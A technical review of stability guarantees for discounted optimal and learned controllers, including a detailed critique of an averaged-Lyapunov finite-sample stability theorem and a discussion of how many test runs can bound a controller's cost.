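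| Test | Values of $\gamma$ it certifies as stable |
|---|---|
| $c > (1-\gamma)V$ at every state except the target | 0.97 to 1 |
| Their new sufficient condition | 0.30 to 1 |
| Their necessary and sufficient condition | below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

The first test is strict because it requires $V$ to fall from every state. A stable loop can raise $V$ for a few steps, just as it can move the state further away before bringing it back.

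The new condition only has to rule out directions in which the loop grows. Write the stage cost as $x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$ and let $V(x) = x^\top Px$. The optimal control satisfies $u = -\gamma R^{-1}B^\top P\,x'$, where $B$ is the matrix that multiplies $u$ in the system. The control cost is therefore a function of the next state:

$$u^\top R u = G(x'), \qquad G(x) = \gamma^2\, x^\top P B R^{-1} B^\top P x.$$

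The condition is that $x^\top Qx + G(x) > (1-\gamma)V(x)$ for every $x \ne 0$. Suppose the optimal loop nevertheless multiplied some direction $z$ by a number $\lambda$ with $|\lambda| \ge 1$. The control cost at $z$ would be $\lambda^2 G(z)$ and the next value of $V$ would be $\lambda^2 V(z)$, so by the Bellman equation

$$z^\top Qz + \lambda^2 G(z) = (1 - \gamma\lambda^2)V(z) \le (1-\gamma)V(z).$$

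Since $\lambda^2 G(z) \ge G(z)$, this contradicts the condition. Complex eigenvalues work the same way.

To turn $V$ into a Lyapunov function, the exact test adds a quadratic term that may be negative in some directions. For a known linear system, computing the eigenvalues is simpler, but de Brusse and colleagues have in mind a learner that estimates $V$ and uses it to certify stability. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* also includes a linear example to show how conservative its sufficient conditions are.

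### Near-optimal controllers

A learned controller is at best close to optimal. Suppose that from every state its expected discounted cost exceeds $V$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Even if it acted optimally from the next step on, its total cost would be no higher, so its first action satisfies $c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(x') \le V(x) + \varepsilon$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\,V(x') - V(x) \le \frac{(1-\gamma)V(x) - c(x,u) + \varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

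With the quadratic bounds $c \ge a\|x\|^2$ and $V \le b\|x\|^2$, and $\gamma > 1 - a/b$, this is the drift condition for mean-square boundedness. It gives

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\,\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 \le \frac{b\,\varepsilon}{a\,\big(a - (1-\gamma)b\big)}.$$

For the doubling system at $\gamma = 0.95$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, the bound is $6.7\,\varepsilon$, so a controller that loses at most 0.01 from every starting state has a long-run mean square of at most 0.067. Here a guarantee on reward does limit how large the state can be on average, and a tighter guarantee lowers that limit.

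Each step shrinks the effect of earlier errors by a constant factor, so the errors don't accumulate. *Nonlinear stochastic receding horizon control* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for controllers that re-optimise over a limited horizon at every step. With approximate optimisation, the process still converges exponentially fast to a small neighbourhood of the target. *Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration*, by Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues, studies noise-free systems in which the approximation errors come from value iteration.

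A constant $\varepsilon$ cannot guarantee convergence to zero, because close to the target it is larger than the cost. Convergence requires the loss on each step to shrink with the cost. If the loss is at most a fraction $\theta$ of the current cost, then $\gamma > 1 - (1-\theta)/C$ is enough for exponential mean-square stability. With $C = 5$ and $\theta = 1/2$, any $\gamma$ above 0.9 is enough.

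The argument doesn't apply to the pole that nobody can raise. If a fallen pole costs 1 per step forever, then $V = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $C$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the condition $\gamma > 1 - 1/C$ would require $\gamma > \gamma$, which is impossible. The argument also doesn't apply directly to Zurek and Chen's theorem on an unbounded state space, because the theorem requires bounded rewards and the argument requires a cost that keeps growing.

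### Average cost and regret

With additive noise and a cost of at least $a\|x\|^2$, the undiscounted total is always infinite, so the natural replacement is the average cost per step,

$$\ell = \limsup_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}\,c(x_k,u_k).$$

If $\ell$ is finite, the long-run time average of $\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2$ is at most $\ell/a$. In the doubling system with additive noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and cost $x^2 + u^2$, the best controller is $u = -1.618\,x$, with an average cost of $4.24\,\sigma^2$. Here $a = 1$, so the bound on the average mean square is also $4.24\,\sigma^2$, while the true value is $1.17\,\sigma^2$.

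A finite average cost rules out many unstable loops. The mean square of a random walk grows in proportion to time, so its average cost is infinite. The noisy loop with multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 also has an infinite average cost. For a fixed linear controller on a linear system, a finite average cost implies that the mean square stays bounded.

For a controller that keeps learning, the regret after $N$ steps is the total expected cost minus $N$ times the best possible average cost. A typical goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than $N$, so that the average cost converges to the best possible one. Sublinear regret therefore bounds the time average of the mean square, but it does not give a bound that holds at every step. Suppose, for example, that the learner runs an experiment at steps 4, 16, 64 and so on, and that the experiment at step $4^j$ adds $2^j$ to both the cost and the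 mean square at that step. After about a million steps, the experiments have added 2,046 to the total cost, or about 0.002 per step. The regret grows only like $\sqrt N$, but the peaks of the mean square grow without limit.

For linear systems with a quadratic cost, the discounted problem gives a stronger result. With additive noise, $V(x) = x^\top Px + \gamma s/(1-\gamma)$, where $s$ is the expected value of $w^\top P w$. Putting this into the Bellman equation gives

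$$\mathbb{E}\big[x'^\top P x'\big] - x^\top P x = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,x^\top Px - c(x,u)}{\gamma} + s.$$

This is the noise-free formula with a constant added. The loop is therefore mean-square bounded at every step if $x^\top Px \le C\,c$ with $c \ge a\|x\|^2$ and $\gamma > 1 - 1/C$. Granzotto and colleagues also allow multiplicative noise, and give conditions for mean-square boundedness, mean-square stability and recurrence. Some of their conditions guarantee the property for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1, and tighter ones apply to a given value of $\gamma$.

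### Semi-global practical recurrence

Moldenhauer and colleagues extend this analysis to general nonlinear systems with noise. Write $V_\gamma$ for the optimal cost at discount factor $\gamma$. Their two main assumptions are:

- **Cost-controllability.** There are constants $e_1, e_2 \ge 0$, a bounded family of numbers $c_\gamma \ge 0$ and an increasing function $\alpha_V$ such that, for every $\gamma$ and every state,
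$$-e_1 \le V_\gamma(x) - \frac{c_\gamma}{1-\gamma} \le e_2 + \alpha_V(\|x\|).$$
- **Detectability.** There is a non-negative $W$, itself bounded by a function of $\|x\|$, such that
$$\mathbb{E}\,W(x') - W(x) \le -\alpha_W(\|x\|) + c(x,u) + d.$$

Both $\alpha$ functions start at zero and increase without limit. $c_\gamma$ acts as a minimum long-run average cost, and $d$ allows for noise that keeps increasing $W$. So $V_\gamma$ may go to infinity as $\gamma \to 1$, but the difference between its values at two states must stay bounded. The theorem also needs regularity conditions, including that near-optimal controls stay bounded on bounded sets.

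To apply the theorem, choose a radius $r$ for the starts, a failure probability $p$ and a margin $\delta$, all positive. There are then a time $T$ and a threshold $\gamma^* < 1$ such that, for every $\gamma$ between $\gamma^*$ and 1, a run that starts within $r$ of the target enters the set

$$\big\{x : \alpha_W(\|x\|) \le c_\gamma + d + \delta\big\}$$

within $T$ steps with probability greater than $1 - p$. For a near-optimal controller, the permitted one-step loss is added to the right-hand side, which enlarges the set.

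The proof has the same structure as Foster's criterion. By a lemma, the run stays within some radius $\Delta$ for $T$ steps with high probability. If $(1-\gamma)\alpha_V(\Delta)$ is small enough, the function $V_\gamma + W/\gamma$, shifted by a constant to make it non-negative, falls in expectation by at least $\delta/2$ per step while the run is inside $\Delta$ but outside the set. This can't continue for $T$ steps, because the function would become negative.

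The constants in the proof can be extremely conservative. For the doubling system with Gaussian noise, cost $x^2 + u^2$, $r = 10\sigma$, $p = 1\%$ and $\delta = \sigma^2$, the set is roughly the interval within $2.3\sigma$ of zero. The optimal loop for $\gamma$ near 1 usually reaches this set in about two steps, but the formula for $T$ gives about 171,000. The resulting $\gamma^*$ differs from 1 by less than $10^{-100{,}000}$, even though the loop is mean-square bounded for every $\gamma$ above 1/3. The gap arises because the lemma uses one radius for all discount factors, including those near zero at which the state doubles at every step. A proof for this one system would give a far better bound, so the theorem is useful for showing which properties survive, but not for choosing $\gamma$.

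Moldenhauer and colleagues borrow an analogy from Grammatico, Subbaraman and Teel. A robot walking on randomly rough ground will eventually fall with probability one, but until then it keeps returning to certain postures. In the theorem, a fall corresponds to a run leaving the region where a given $\gamma$ is large enough. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 makes this region larger and the expected time to failure longer.

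The analogy fits the theorem's conclusion better than its assumptions, because the theorem is useful for walking only if the robot can get up after a fall. Suppose a fallen robot can never get up and incurs a cost of 1 per step, so that its $V_\gamma$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If some controller avoids falling at a lower average cost, the difference in $V_\gamma$ between standing and lying goes to infinity as $\gamma \to 1$, which violates cost-controllability. If every controller falls after a finite expected time, the assumption can hold, but $c_\gamma$ then tends to 1 and the recurrent set includes the fallen state.

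Recurrence is also much weaker than mean-square stability because it doesn't limit the size of excursions. The noisy loop with multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 shows this when $u = -x$ is the only controller allowed and the cost is $\sqrt{|x|}$. The expected square root of the distance between two runs with the same noise shrinks by 3.4% per step, so the starting point changes the total cost by at most about $29\sqrt{|x_0|}$ for any $\gamma$. All the assumptions therefore hold, but the mean square diverges.

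This can't happen if the growth functions are quadratic. With $\alpha_W = a\|x\|^2$, $\alpha_V = b\|x\|^2$ and $W = 0$, the one-step formula for $V_\gamma$ shows that the optimal loop is mean-square bounded for every $\gamma > 1 - a/b$. Moldenhauer and colleagues obtain a weaker conclusion because they allow any growth rate. They also show that, under additional continuity assumptions, recurrence persists despite small errors in the model, the measured state and the control, which matters for a controller designed in simulation.

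### When a theorem assumes that the optimum is stable

Policy iteration alternates between computing the cost of the current controller and choosing, at each state, the action that minimises the immediate cost plus $\gamma$ times the computed cost from the next state. In *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024) show that, for noise-free systems, policy iteration produces a stabilising controller after finitely many rounds. The initial controller may be unstable as long as its discounted cost is finite.

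If $V^i$ is the cost of the controller after $i$ rounds, they prove that

$$V^i(x) - V(x) \le \gamma^i\,\big(V^0 - V\big)(x_i^*),$$

where $x_i^*$ is the state that the optimal loop reaches from $x$ after $i$ steps. If the optimal loop is stable, $x_i^*$ approaches the target, so the bound shrinks faster than $\gamma^i$ alone. Standard bounds ignore this and blow up as $\gamma \to 1$.

The result explicitly assumes that the optimal controller is stable. When the bounds are proportional, requiring $\gamma > 1 - a/b$ ensures this. The discount factor must therefore be high enough for the optimal controller to be stable and low enough for the initial controller to have a finite cost. The paper's example is a system with three state variables and two controls, in which the initial controller makes one coordinate grow by a fifteenth at each step. Here $\gamma$ must lie between about 0.77 and 0.88,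 and at $\gamma = 0.86$ the formula guarantees exponential stability after 20 rounds. If a method changes the discount factor in stages, as Zhang and Jia's does, no single value of $\gamma$ has to meet both requirements.

Theorems about learning during operation need the same scrutiny. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that divides a run into segments and uses Thompson sampling to choose a new controller for each one. The method draws a cost function at random from the distribution that fits the data so far, then selects the best controller for that function. The paper bounds each segment's regret by a constant plus a term that decays exponentially, and reports that the closed loop is mean-square bounded.

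The regret bound alone could not establish stability. It compares the learned controller with the optimal one, so being close to the optimal controller can imply stability only if the optimal controller is itself stable. A cost summed over a finite segment doesn't ensure that. The reward is also inversely proportional to the cost, so segments that cost a million and a billion both have rewards near zero, and the regret hardly distinguishes them.

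The basic regret analysis also assumes that every segment starts from the same state, which prevents growth from carrying over between segments, although an extension relaxes this assumption. Zheng and colleagues also assume that the state, the control and the disturbance have bounded second moments, which for the state is already mean-square boundedness. They use this assumption to justify a variance condition in their learning theorem.

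## Can a Lyapunov condition checked on sampled runs supply the guarantee?

The stability results of the last section need a bound on the optimal cost, or on its expected change, at every state. A learner can't check such a bound from recorded runs alone. In a series of papers, Minghao Han, Lixian Zhang and several co-authors have tried to avoid this problem by averaging the Lyapunov inequality over the states that the runs visit, so that one number replaces infinitely many checks. The 2026 paper by Han and colleagues makes the strongest claim, which is that finitely many runs of finite length can establish mean-square stability with a stated confidence. A short calculation shows that no set of runs can meet the conditions of the paper's theorem. Controllers trained with the averaged inequality have still done well in simulation.

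### One average instead of every state

Write $L$ for the Lyapunov function, since $V$ has stood for the optimal cost, and $x'$ for the state after $x$. The usual drift condition requires $\mathbb{E}[L(x') \mid x] - L(x) \le -\alpha_3\, c(x)$ at every state. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, require it only on average:

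$$\alpha_1 c(x) \le L(x) \le \alpha_2 c(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bar\mu}\big[L(x') - L(x)\big] \le -\alpha_3\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bar\mu}\, c(x).$$

The constants $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3$ are positive. $\bar\mu$ is the long-run average of the state's distributions $\mu_0, \mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$, so it is roughly the distribution of the state at a step chosen at random from a very long run.

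The theorem's two main assumptions are that the distribution of the state converges to a unique stationary distribution $q$, and that the starting states have positive probability density everywhere in some region $c(x) \le b$ around the target. Han and colleagues conclude that the expected cost tends to zero from every start in that region.

Their proof first notes that $\bar\mu = q$, because an average of distributions that converge to $q$ also converges to $q$. It then adds up the expected changes in $L$ along a run of $N$ steps. Each intermediate value of $L$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last and the first remain:

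$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,L(x_N) - \mathbb{E}\,L(x_0)\Big) \le -\alpha_3\, \mathbb{E}_q\, c(x).$$

Since $L$ is never negative, the left-hand side is at least zero. So $\mathbb{E}_q\,c(x)$ cannot be positive, and the long-run expected cost is zero. The last step rules out starting states in the region from which the cost stays positive. The paper's argument is that any such state would make the average over all starting states positive.

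The 2019 paper by Han and colleagues has a version of this theorem for systems with a disturbance $w$. It adds $\eta\|w\|$ to the right-hand side, where $\eta$ limits how strongly the disturbance may affect the cost, and requires the inequality to hold for every disturbance up to a certain size. During training, a second network searches for the most damaging disturbances.

Yao, Han and colleagues adapted the method in 2024 to plants made of several interacting parts. Each part has its own controller and its own Lyapunov function, and $L$ is the sum of these functions. The controllers exchange single numbers during training and nothing afterwards. They tested the method on a simulated chemical plant with two reactors and a separator.

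### The finite-sample theorem

All three versions need unlimited data, because $\bar\mu$ is an average over infinitely many steps. The 2026 paper by Han and colleagues replaces it with $M$ independent runs of $T$ steps each. The cost is now the clipped cost $c(x) = \min(\|x\|^2, \bar c)$. For step $k$ of run $m$, define

$$\Delta_{k,m} = L(x_{k+1,m}) - L(x_{k,m}) + \alpha_3\, c(x_{k,m}).$$

A third assumption limits how slowly the distribution of the state converges. In terms of the total variation distance, it says that for some exponent $\kappa$ between 0 and 1,

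$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\|\mu_k - q\| \le T^{\kappa} \quad \text{for every } T.$$

Han and colleagues call this exponent $\gamma$, but it has nothing to do with the discount factor. Let $b_1 = (\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c$ and $b_2 = (2\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c$. The theorem has two conditions on the data:

$$T \ge \left(\frac{b_1}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\kappa)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Delta_{k,m} \le -\epsilon,$$

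for some $\epsilon > 0$. If both hold, the theorem says, the loop is mean-square stable with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-2M\left(\frac{\epsilon - 2b_1T^{\kappa-1}}{b_2}\right)^2\right).$$

A given closed loop either is mean-square stable or isn't, so the probability has to refer to the sampled runs, which might be misleading.

The proof bounds two errors. The first comes from stopping at step $T$, which by the third assumption changes the expected average of $\Delta$ by at most $2b_1T^{\kappa-1}$. The second comes from having only $M$ runs. The average of $\Delta$ over one run lies in an interval of width at most $b_2$, and Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of independent bounded quantities, gives the exponential. Only $M$ appears in front of the square because the steps within a run are not independent samples.

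### L-REINFORCE and the cart-pole test

To find a controller that meets the second condition, Han and colleagues add up the changes in $L$ again. The expected average of $\Delta$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,L(x_{T+1}) - \mathbb{E}\,L(x_1)\Big) + \frac{\alpha_3}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,c(x_k).$$

The controller cannot affect the initial state, so lowering this quantity means lowering the sum of $L(x_{T+1})$ and $\alpha_3$ times the undiscounted cost of the run. Han and colleagues' algorithm, L-REINFORCE, does this with the policy gradient of ordinary REINFORCE. If $L = c$ and $\alpha_3 = 1$, the gradients of the two algorithms agree up to a constant factor, so Han and colleagues regard REINFORCE as a special case.

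In each round, L-REINFORCE collects 20 runs of 250 steps, adjusts the controller and then updates $L$, which has the form

$$L(x) = \big(f(x) - f(0)\big)^2 + 0.01\,c(x).$$

Here $f$ is a neural network trained to predict the discounted future cost with $\gamma = 0.995$. The algorithm stops when the average of $\Delta$ is below $-\epsilon$ for some positive $\alpha_3$. The reported settings are $\alpha_3 = 0.005$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $\bar c = 1{,}000$.

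In the runs that Han and colleagues plot, the L-REINFORCE controller brought the cart to the centre and settled the pole from several starting points. REINFORCE used the same number and length of runs in each round but failed to settle the system.

This is weak evidence that the Lyapunov term made the difference. REINFORCE used the distance as its stage cost, while L-REINFORCE used the clipped squared distance. Training runs also ended when the pole leaned by more than 0.35 radians, and because the stage cost is non-negative, ending a run early keeps its total cost low. L-REINFORCE subtracts 10 from each stage cost when it trains $f$, which favours longer runs, but Han and colleagues don't report a similar correction for REINFORCE. They also don't report results from repeated trainings.

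The published gradient also mistakenly omits the factor $\alpha_3$ in front of the stage costs. At $\alpha_3 = 0.005$, this gives the final charge 200 times less weight than the condition implies. The error can change which controller has the lower total, as it does for the earlier controllers A and B. Controller A shrinks the angle and the cart's distance by 0.1% per step, while B halves the angle but lets the distance grow by 0.1%. If both quantities start with mean square 1 and $L = c$, the total cost plus the final charge over 250 steps is 395 for A and 327 for B, so the unstable controller B scores better under the published formula. With the final charge multiplied by 200, the totals are 636 for A and 655 for B, so the stable controller A scores better.

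### The Lyapunov function cancels out

The objections below are new calculations, not results from these papers or from a published critique. Those concerning the 2026 theorem refer to the preprint. The *Automatica* record for the journal version by Han and colleagues lists no correction, and the critical note by Osinenko and colleagues concerns a different method.

Start with unlimited data. One step of the closed loop leaves the stationary distribution $q$ unchanged, so if $x$ has distribution $q$, then $x'$ has it too. Hence

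$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[L(x') - L(x)\big] = 0$$

for every function $L$ with a finite mean under $q$, whether or not the loop is stable. Take $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $L = x^2$. The expected change at $x$ is $\sigma^2 - 0.75\,x^2$, so $L$ falls far from the target and rises near it. The stationary variance is $\frac43\sigma^2$, and the average change is exactly zero.

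The averaged condition therefore reduces to $\alpha_3\,\mathbb{E}_q\,c(x) \le 0$, which means the long-run average cost is zero. A trained network has no advantage over $L = c$ here. The pointwise condition is useful because it constrains single steps and implies a result about long-run behavior. Anyone who could check the averaged condition would already know whether the long-run average cost is zero.

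The 2019 version also has a strict inequality that cannot hold without a disturbance, because the left-hand side is then at least zero and the right-hand side is at most zero. Changing $<$ to $\le$ fixes this. But the long-run average of a disturbance with finite total energy is zero, so the repaired inequality does not bound the total cost that such a disturbance causes.

Even a long-run average cost of zero does not guarantee mean-square stability. The unreliable actuator with gain 4 is a counterexample. Its distribution converges to a point mass at the target, so its average cost under $q$ is zero and the averaged condition holds with $L = c$. It also meets the third assumption of the 2026 theorem, with $\kappa = 0.6$. But its expected distance from the target doubles at every step, and the mean square grows even faster.

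The proof fails where it exchanges a limit and an expectation. The limit of the expected costs is infinite here, while the expected cost under the limiting distribution is zero. Clipping the cost makes the exchange valid, but the proof then shows only that the expected clipped cost tends to zero, which is also true of the loop with multipliers 1.5 and 0.5. If the state space is bounded and the clipping level is above the largest possible squared distance, clipping leaves the cost unchanged and the theorem is correct for almost every starting state. In that case, if a loop's distribution converges and its long-run average cost is zero, its expected cost tends to zero.

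"Almost every" is needed because a single start has probability zero, even where the density is positive. For example, a pendulum with friction should come to rest hanging down. If it starts exactly upright and motionless, it stays there, but this one start adds nothing to the average.

### The two conditions of the 2026 theorem exclude each other

With finite data the changes in $L$ still cancel along each run. The sampled average in the second condition equals

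$$\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(L(x_{T+1,m}) - L(x_{1,m})\big) + \frac{\alpha_3}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{T}c(x_{k,m}).$$

The costs and the final values of $L$ are never negative, and no starting value of $L$ exceeds $\alpha_2\bar c$. So the sampled average can't be lower than $-\alpha_2\bar c/T$, and the second condition requires

$$T \le \frac{\alpha_2\bar c}{\epsilon}.$$

The first condition requires $T^{1-\kappa} \ge (\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c/\epsilon$. Since $T \ge T^{1-\kappa}$ and $\alpha_3 > 0$, it follows that

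$$T \ge \frac{(\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c}{\epsilon} > \frac{\alpha_2\bar c}{\epsilon}.$$

The two requirements contradict each other for every system, controller and choice of constants, so the theorem is vacuously true and cannot certify any controller. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\alpha_3 = 0.1$, $\bar c = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 1$, for example, the runs must have at most 1,000 steps and at least 1,100.

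The proof needs an even larger $T$. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if $\epsilon - 2b_1T^{\kappa-1}$ is not negative, so $b_1$ in the first condition should be $2b_1$. The theorem as stated allows this difference to be negative, and squaring it then gives a confidence level that the proof doesn't support.

Han and colleagues plot the confidence for the trained cart-pole controller and say it rises sharply once $T$ passes the minimum. The formula gives this rise if $\epsilon$ stays fixed while $T$ grows. But $\epsilon$ stands for a measured decrease, and the largest possible decrease shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

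The reported settings are far from meeting the first condition. The form of $L$ makes $\alpha_2$ at least 0.01, so $b_1 \ge 15$ and $T$ would have to be at least 150,000 steps, or 50 minutes at fifty steps a second, but the training runs had 250 steps. If $f$ differs by 1 between the target and a state one metre away, the minimum rises to about ten million steps. Even if each run were unlimited in length, 20 runs would give a confidence of at most $6 \times 10^{-10}$, and reaching 95% would take about 94 billion runs.

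A valid $\alpha_2$ may not exist. The network $f$ uses rectified linear units, so its output can grow without limit as the state moves away, while $\alpha_2\,c(x)$ stops growing once $c(x)$ is clipped. The upper bound on $L$ then fails unless the state stays in a bounded region.

The stopping rule of L-REINFORCE uses only the second condition, which an unstable controller can pass. Controller B does so with $L = c$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.0001$. Over 250 steps, the angle's contribution to $L$ falls from 1 to almost zero, while the cart's rises from 1 to 1.65. The expected average of $\Delta$ is about −0.0013, below the required −0.0001, although the cart is drifting away. B passes with runs of up to 326 steps and fails with longer ones. At the reported $\alpha_3 = 0.005$, B would fail with 250 steps, but so would the stable controller A. The stopping rule allows any positive $\alpha_3$.

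### Assumptions that rule out the conclusion

Some of the assumptions are hard to reconcile with a loop that settles at a point. For a mean-square stable loop, $q$ can only be a point mass at the target, so the third assumption becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Pr(x_k \ne 0) \le T^\kappa.$$

The assumption holds only if the proportion of time that a run spends away from the exact target approaches zero. If the run never lands exactly on the target, the sum equals $T$ and the assumption fails from $T = 2$ onwards. This happens with the unreliable actuator at a gain of 1.6, even though that gain is mean-square stable. If the next state has a probability density, as in Han and colleagues' description of the system, the chance of landing exactly on the target is zero, so no convergent loop meets the assumption. Using the Wasserstein distance would avoid this problem, but the error bound would then need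 $L$ to be smooth as well as bounded.

In the 2020 paper, Han and colleagues justify exchanging the limit and the expectation by assuming that the state's probability density stays below some constant $B$ at all times. This prevents the distribution from concentrating at a point. In one dimension, the mean distance from the target is smallest when the probability is spread evenly over an interval of length $1/B$ centered on the target. The mean distance is then $1/(4B)$, so it can never fall below that value, which contradicts the theorem's conclusion that it tends to zero. The 2019 proof assumes that the density is below 1, which in one dimension keeps the mean distance above $1/4$.

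Yao and colleagues include in their definition of stability ergodicity, which they explain requires every state to be reachable from every other. A loop that settles at the target can't meet this requirement, because no other state is reachable from the target.

The cart-pole controllers fail the averaged condition for every $L$ and every $\alpha_3$, however well they balance the pole. Their softmax output always leaves some chance of a push, so they keep disturbing the cart even at the target, and the long-run average cost is therefore positive.

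### Could better constants rescue a finite-sample certificate?

Finite data can't distinguish a long-run cost of zero from a very small one, so a sharper proof would not help. In the doubling system without noise, the controller $u = -2x$ reaches the target in one step and stays there. If a disturbance moves the state by 1 unit in a random direction with probability one in a million at each step, the mean square stays at $10^{-6}$, so the loop is not mean-square stable. With or without this disturbance, the loop meets the convergence assumptions, including the third, for every $\kappa$.

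Twenty runs of 250 steps contain 5,000 steps, and with probability 99.5% no disturbance occurs in any of them. The recorded data are then the same for both loops, so any test that passes the first loop 95% of the time passes the second at least 94.5% of the time. More data don't help, because a rarer disturbance would have the same effect. Unless other knowledge about the system excludes rare events, a finite sample can at best support a bound such as "the mean clipped cost at step 250 is below 0.5".

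### What remains as a training method

The algorithms can still train good controllers. Han and colleagues tested the 2019 method on a simulated cart and pole, with impulses four to six times as large as the strongest control action. They trained each method from ten random initialisations and evaluated every controller in 500 episodes. The 2019 method's controllers dropped the pole less often than those of two other learning methods, and less often than two model-based controllers that were given the equations of motion.

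In their 2020 paper, Han and colleagues compared their actor-critic method with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that also rewards random actions. The two reached similar total costs on cart-pole and three robot tasks. On two simulated gene networks, where the controller had to make a protein's concentration follow a reference signal, all the plotted runs of the new method converged to the reference, while those of soft actor-critic diverged or kept oscillating around it. The new method also performed better when the pole length or gene parameters were changed, even though Han and colleagues excluded the soft actor-critic controllers that had failed in training.

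These are good results for a training method, but a plot of 20 runs or a count of dropped poles is not evidence for the theorem. One of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They trained the critic to predict the cost over the next 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps, or over an infinite discounted horizon, and then hit the cart with a single strong impulse. Fewer poles fell when the horizon was shorter. Since $L$ cancels out of the averaged condition, the choice of $L$ must have affected the result through the training.

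The update rule makes this plausible. The algorithm draws recorded transitions, many of them from earlier controllers, and adjusts the current controller so that its next action has a lower predicted cost. Actor-critic methods generally do something similar. The main differences are that the critic's output is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and that the weight on the predicted cost rises while the sampled condition fails. Because the transitions come from a mixture of old controllers, the changes in $L$ don't cancel in this average, and the condition pushes $L$ down across the states in the data, but this doesn't prove anything about the final controller's long-run behaviour.

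The most useful part of L-REINFORCE is probably the penalty at the end of each run. Without it, the reward from a 250-step run doesn't depend on where the cart is at step 251. The comparison between A and B shows, without relying on the theorem, that a large enough penalty can reverse a preference for a drifting controller.

### What a batch of runs can show

In the loop with multipliers 1.5 and 0.5, the mean square at step 20 is 87, and two thirds of it comes from rare runs that occur about once in 5,000. A batch of 100 runs misses all of these rare runs 98% of the time. In 55% of batches, no run has more than 15 multiplications by 1.5, and the estimated mean square in those batches averages 3.8. An engineer would need about 15,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the rare runs.

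Without a limit on the distance, no number of successful runs bounds the mean square. If one run in a million ends up a million units away, such runs add a million to the mean square, and a test with 15,000 runs will almost certainly include none of them.

The clipped cost is easier to bound because it lies between 0 and $\bar c$. Fix a step $k$ in advance, and let $\hat c$ be the average clipped cost at that step over $M$ independent runs. By Hoeffding's inequality,

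$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}\,c(x_k) \ge \hat c + t\,\bar c\big) \le e^{-2Mt^2}.$$

Setting $t = 0.05$ and the right-hand side to 5% gives $M = \ln 20/0.005 \approx 600$. So 600 runs are enough to bound the mean clipped cost to within 5% of the clip value with 95% confidence, for any system and controller.

With 600 runs, the margin is 5% of the clip $\bar c$, so whether it is small enough depends on the clip. At $\bar c = 1{,}000$, the margin is 50, the squared distance of a cart about seven metres from the centre, and reducing it to 1 would take about 1.5 million runs. At $\bar c = 10$, just above the 9.9 that a fallen pole adds to the squared distance, the margin is 0.5.

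If every run succeeds, counting runs gives a better bound. Suppose all 600 runs are within 0.1 of the target at step 250. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of all possible runs are further away at that step, because a higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in 600 runs more than 95% of the time. At $\bar c = 10$, the mean clipped cost is then at most $0.01 + 0.005 \times 10 = 0.06$. If buffers, speed limits and the geometry of the pole keep the squared distance below 10, the same bound holds for the mean squared distance at that step.

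Hoeffding's inequality applies to a controller and a test fixed before the runs are collected. L-REINFORCE, however, checks its condition after every round, stops at the first success, and can choose $\alpha_3$ after seeing the data. If an unstable controller has a 5% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it will pass at least one of 100 checks with probability 99.4%. An engineer should therefore fix the controller and the test, then collect new runs.

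Testing all 250 steps at once, with the same 5% margin and 95% confidence overall, takes about 1,700 runs instead of 600. The number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, but it is infinite for an infinitely long run. The test gives no bound for step 251 unless the engineer also knows something about how the closed loop moves from one state to the next.

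## Which methods prove stability for learned controllers, and what do they assume?

In Schoellig and colleagues' table, most families of methods with a closed-loop guarantee assume some knowledge of the system, such as a noise model, a list of possible terms in the equations of motion, or an expert controller. Model-free reinforcement learning starts with little more than a reward. Existing proofs for learned controllers assume full or partial knowledge of the system's equations, a controller that already works, or linearity.

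### Checking a learned Lyapunov function at every state

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, assume that the engineer knows the law of motion $f$, the controller and the distribution of the noise. They train a neural network $V \ge 0$ to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x] \le V(x) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ outside a target region } A.$$

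Such a function is called a ranking supermartingale, a term from the analysis of randomised computer programs, where it is used to prove that a program terminates. The condition on it is Foster's drift condition with $A$ as the exceptional set, so the mean time to reach $A$ is again at most $V(x)/\epsilon$. If runs cannot leave $A$ after entering it, almost every run reaches $A$ and stays there.

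The algorithm alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner samples next states from each state on a grid and adjusts $V$ wherever it does not decrease on average. The verifier then tests the inequality at every grid state. Where the test fails, the learner draws more samples and trains again. The loop ends when every grid state passes or time runs out. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown", since a different $V$ might have worked.

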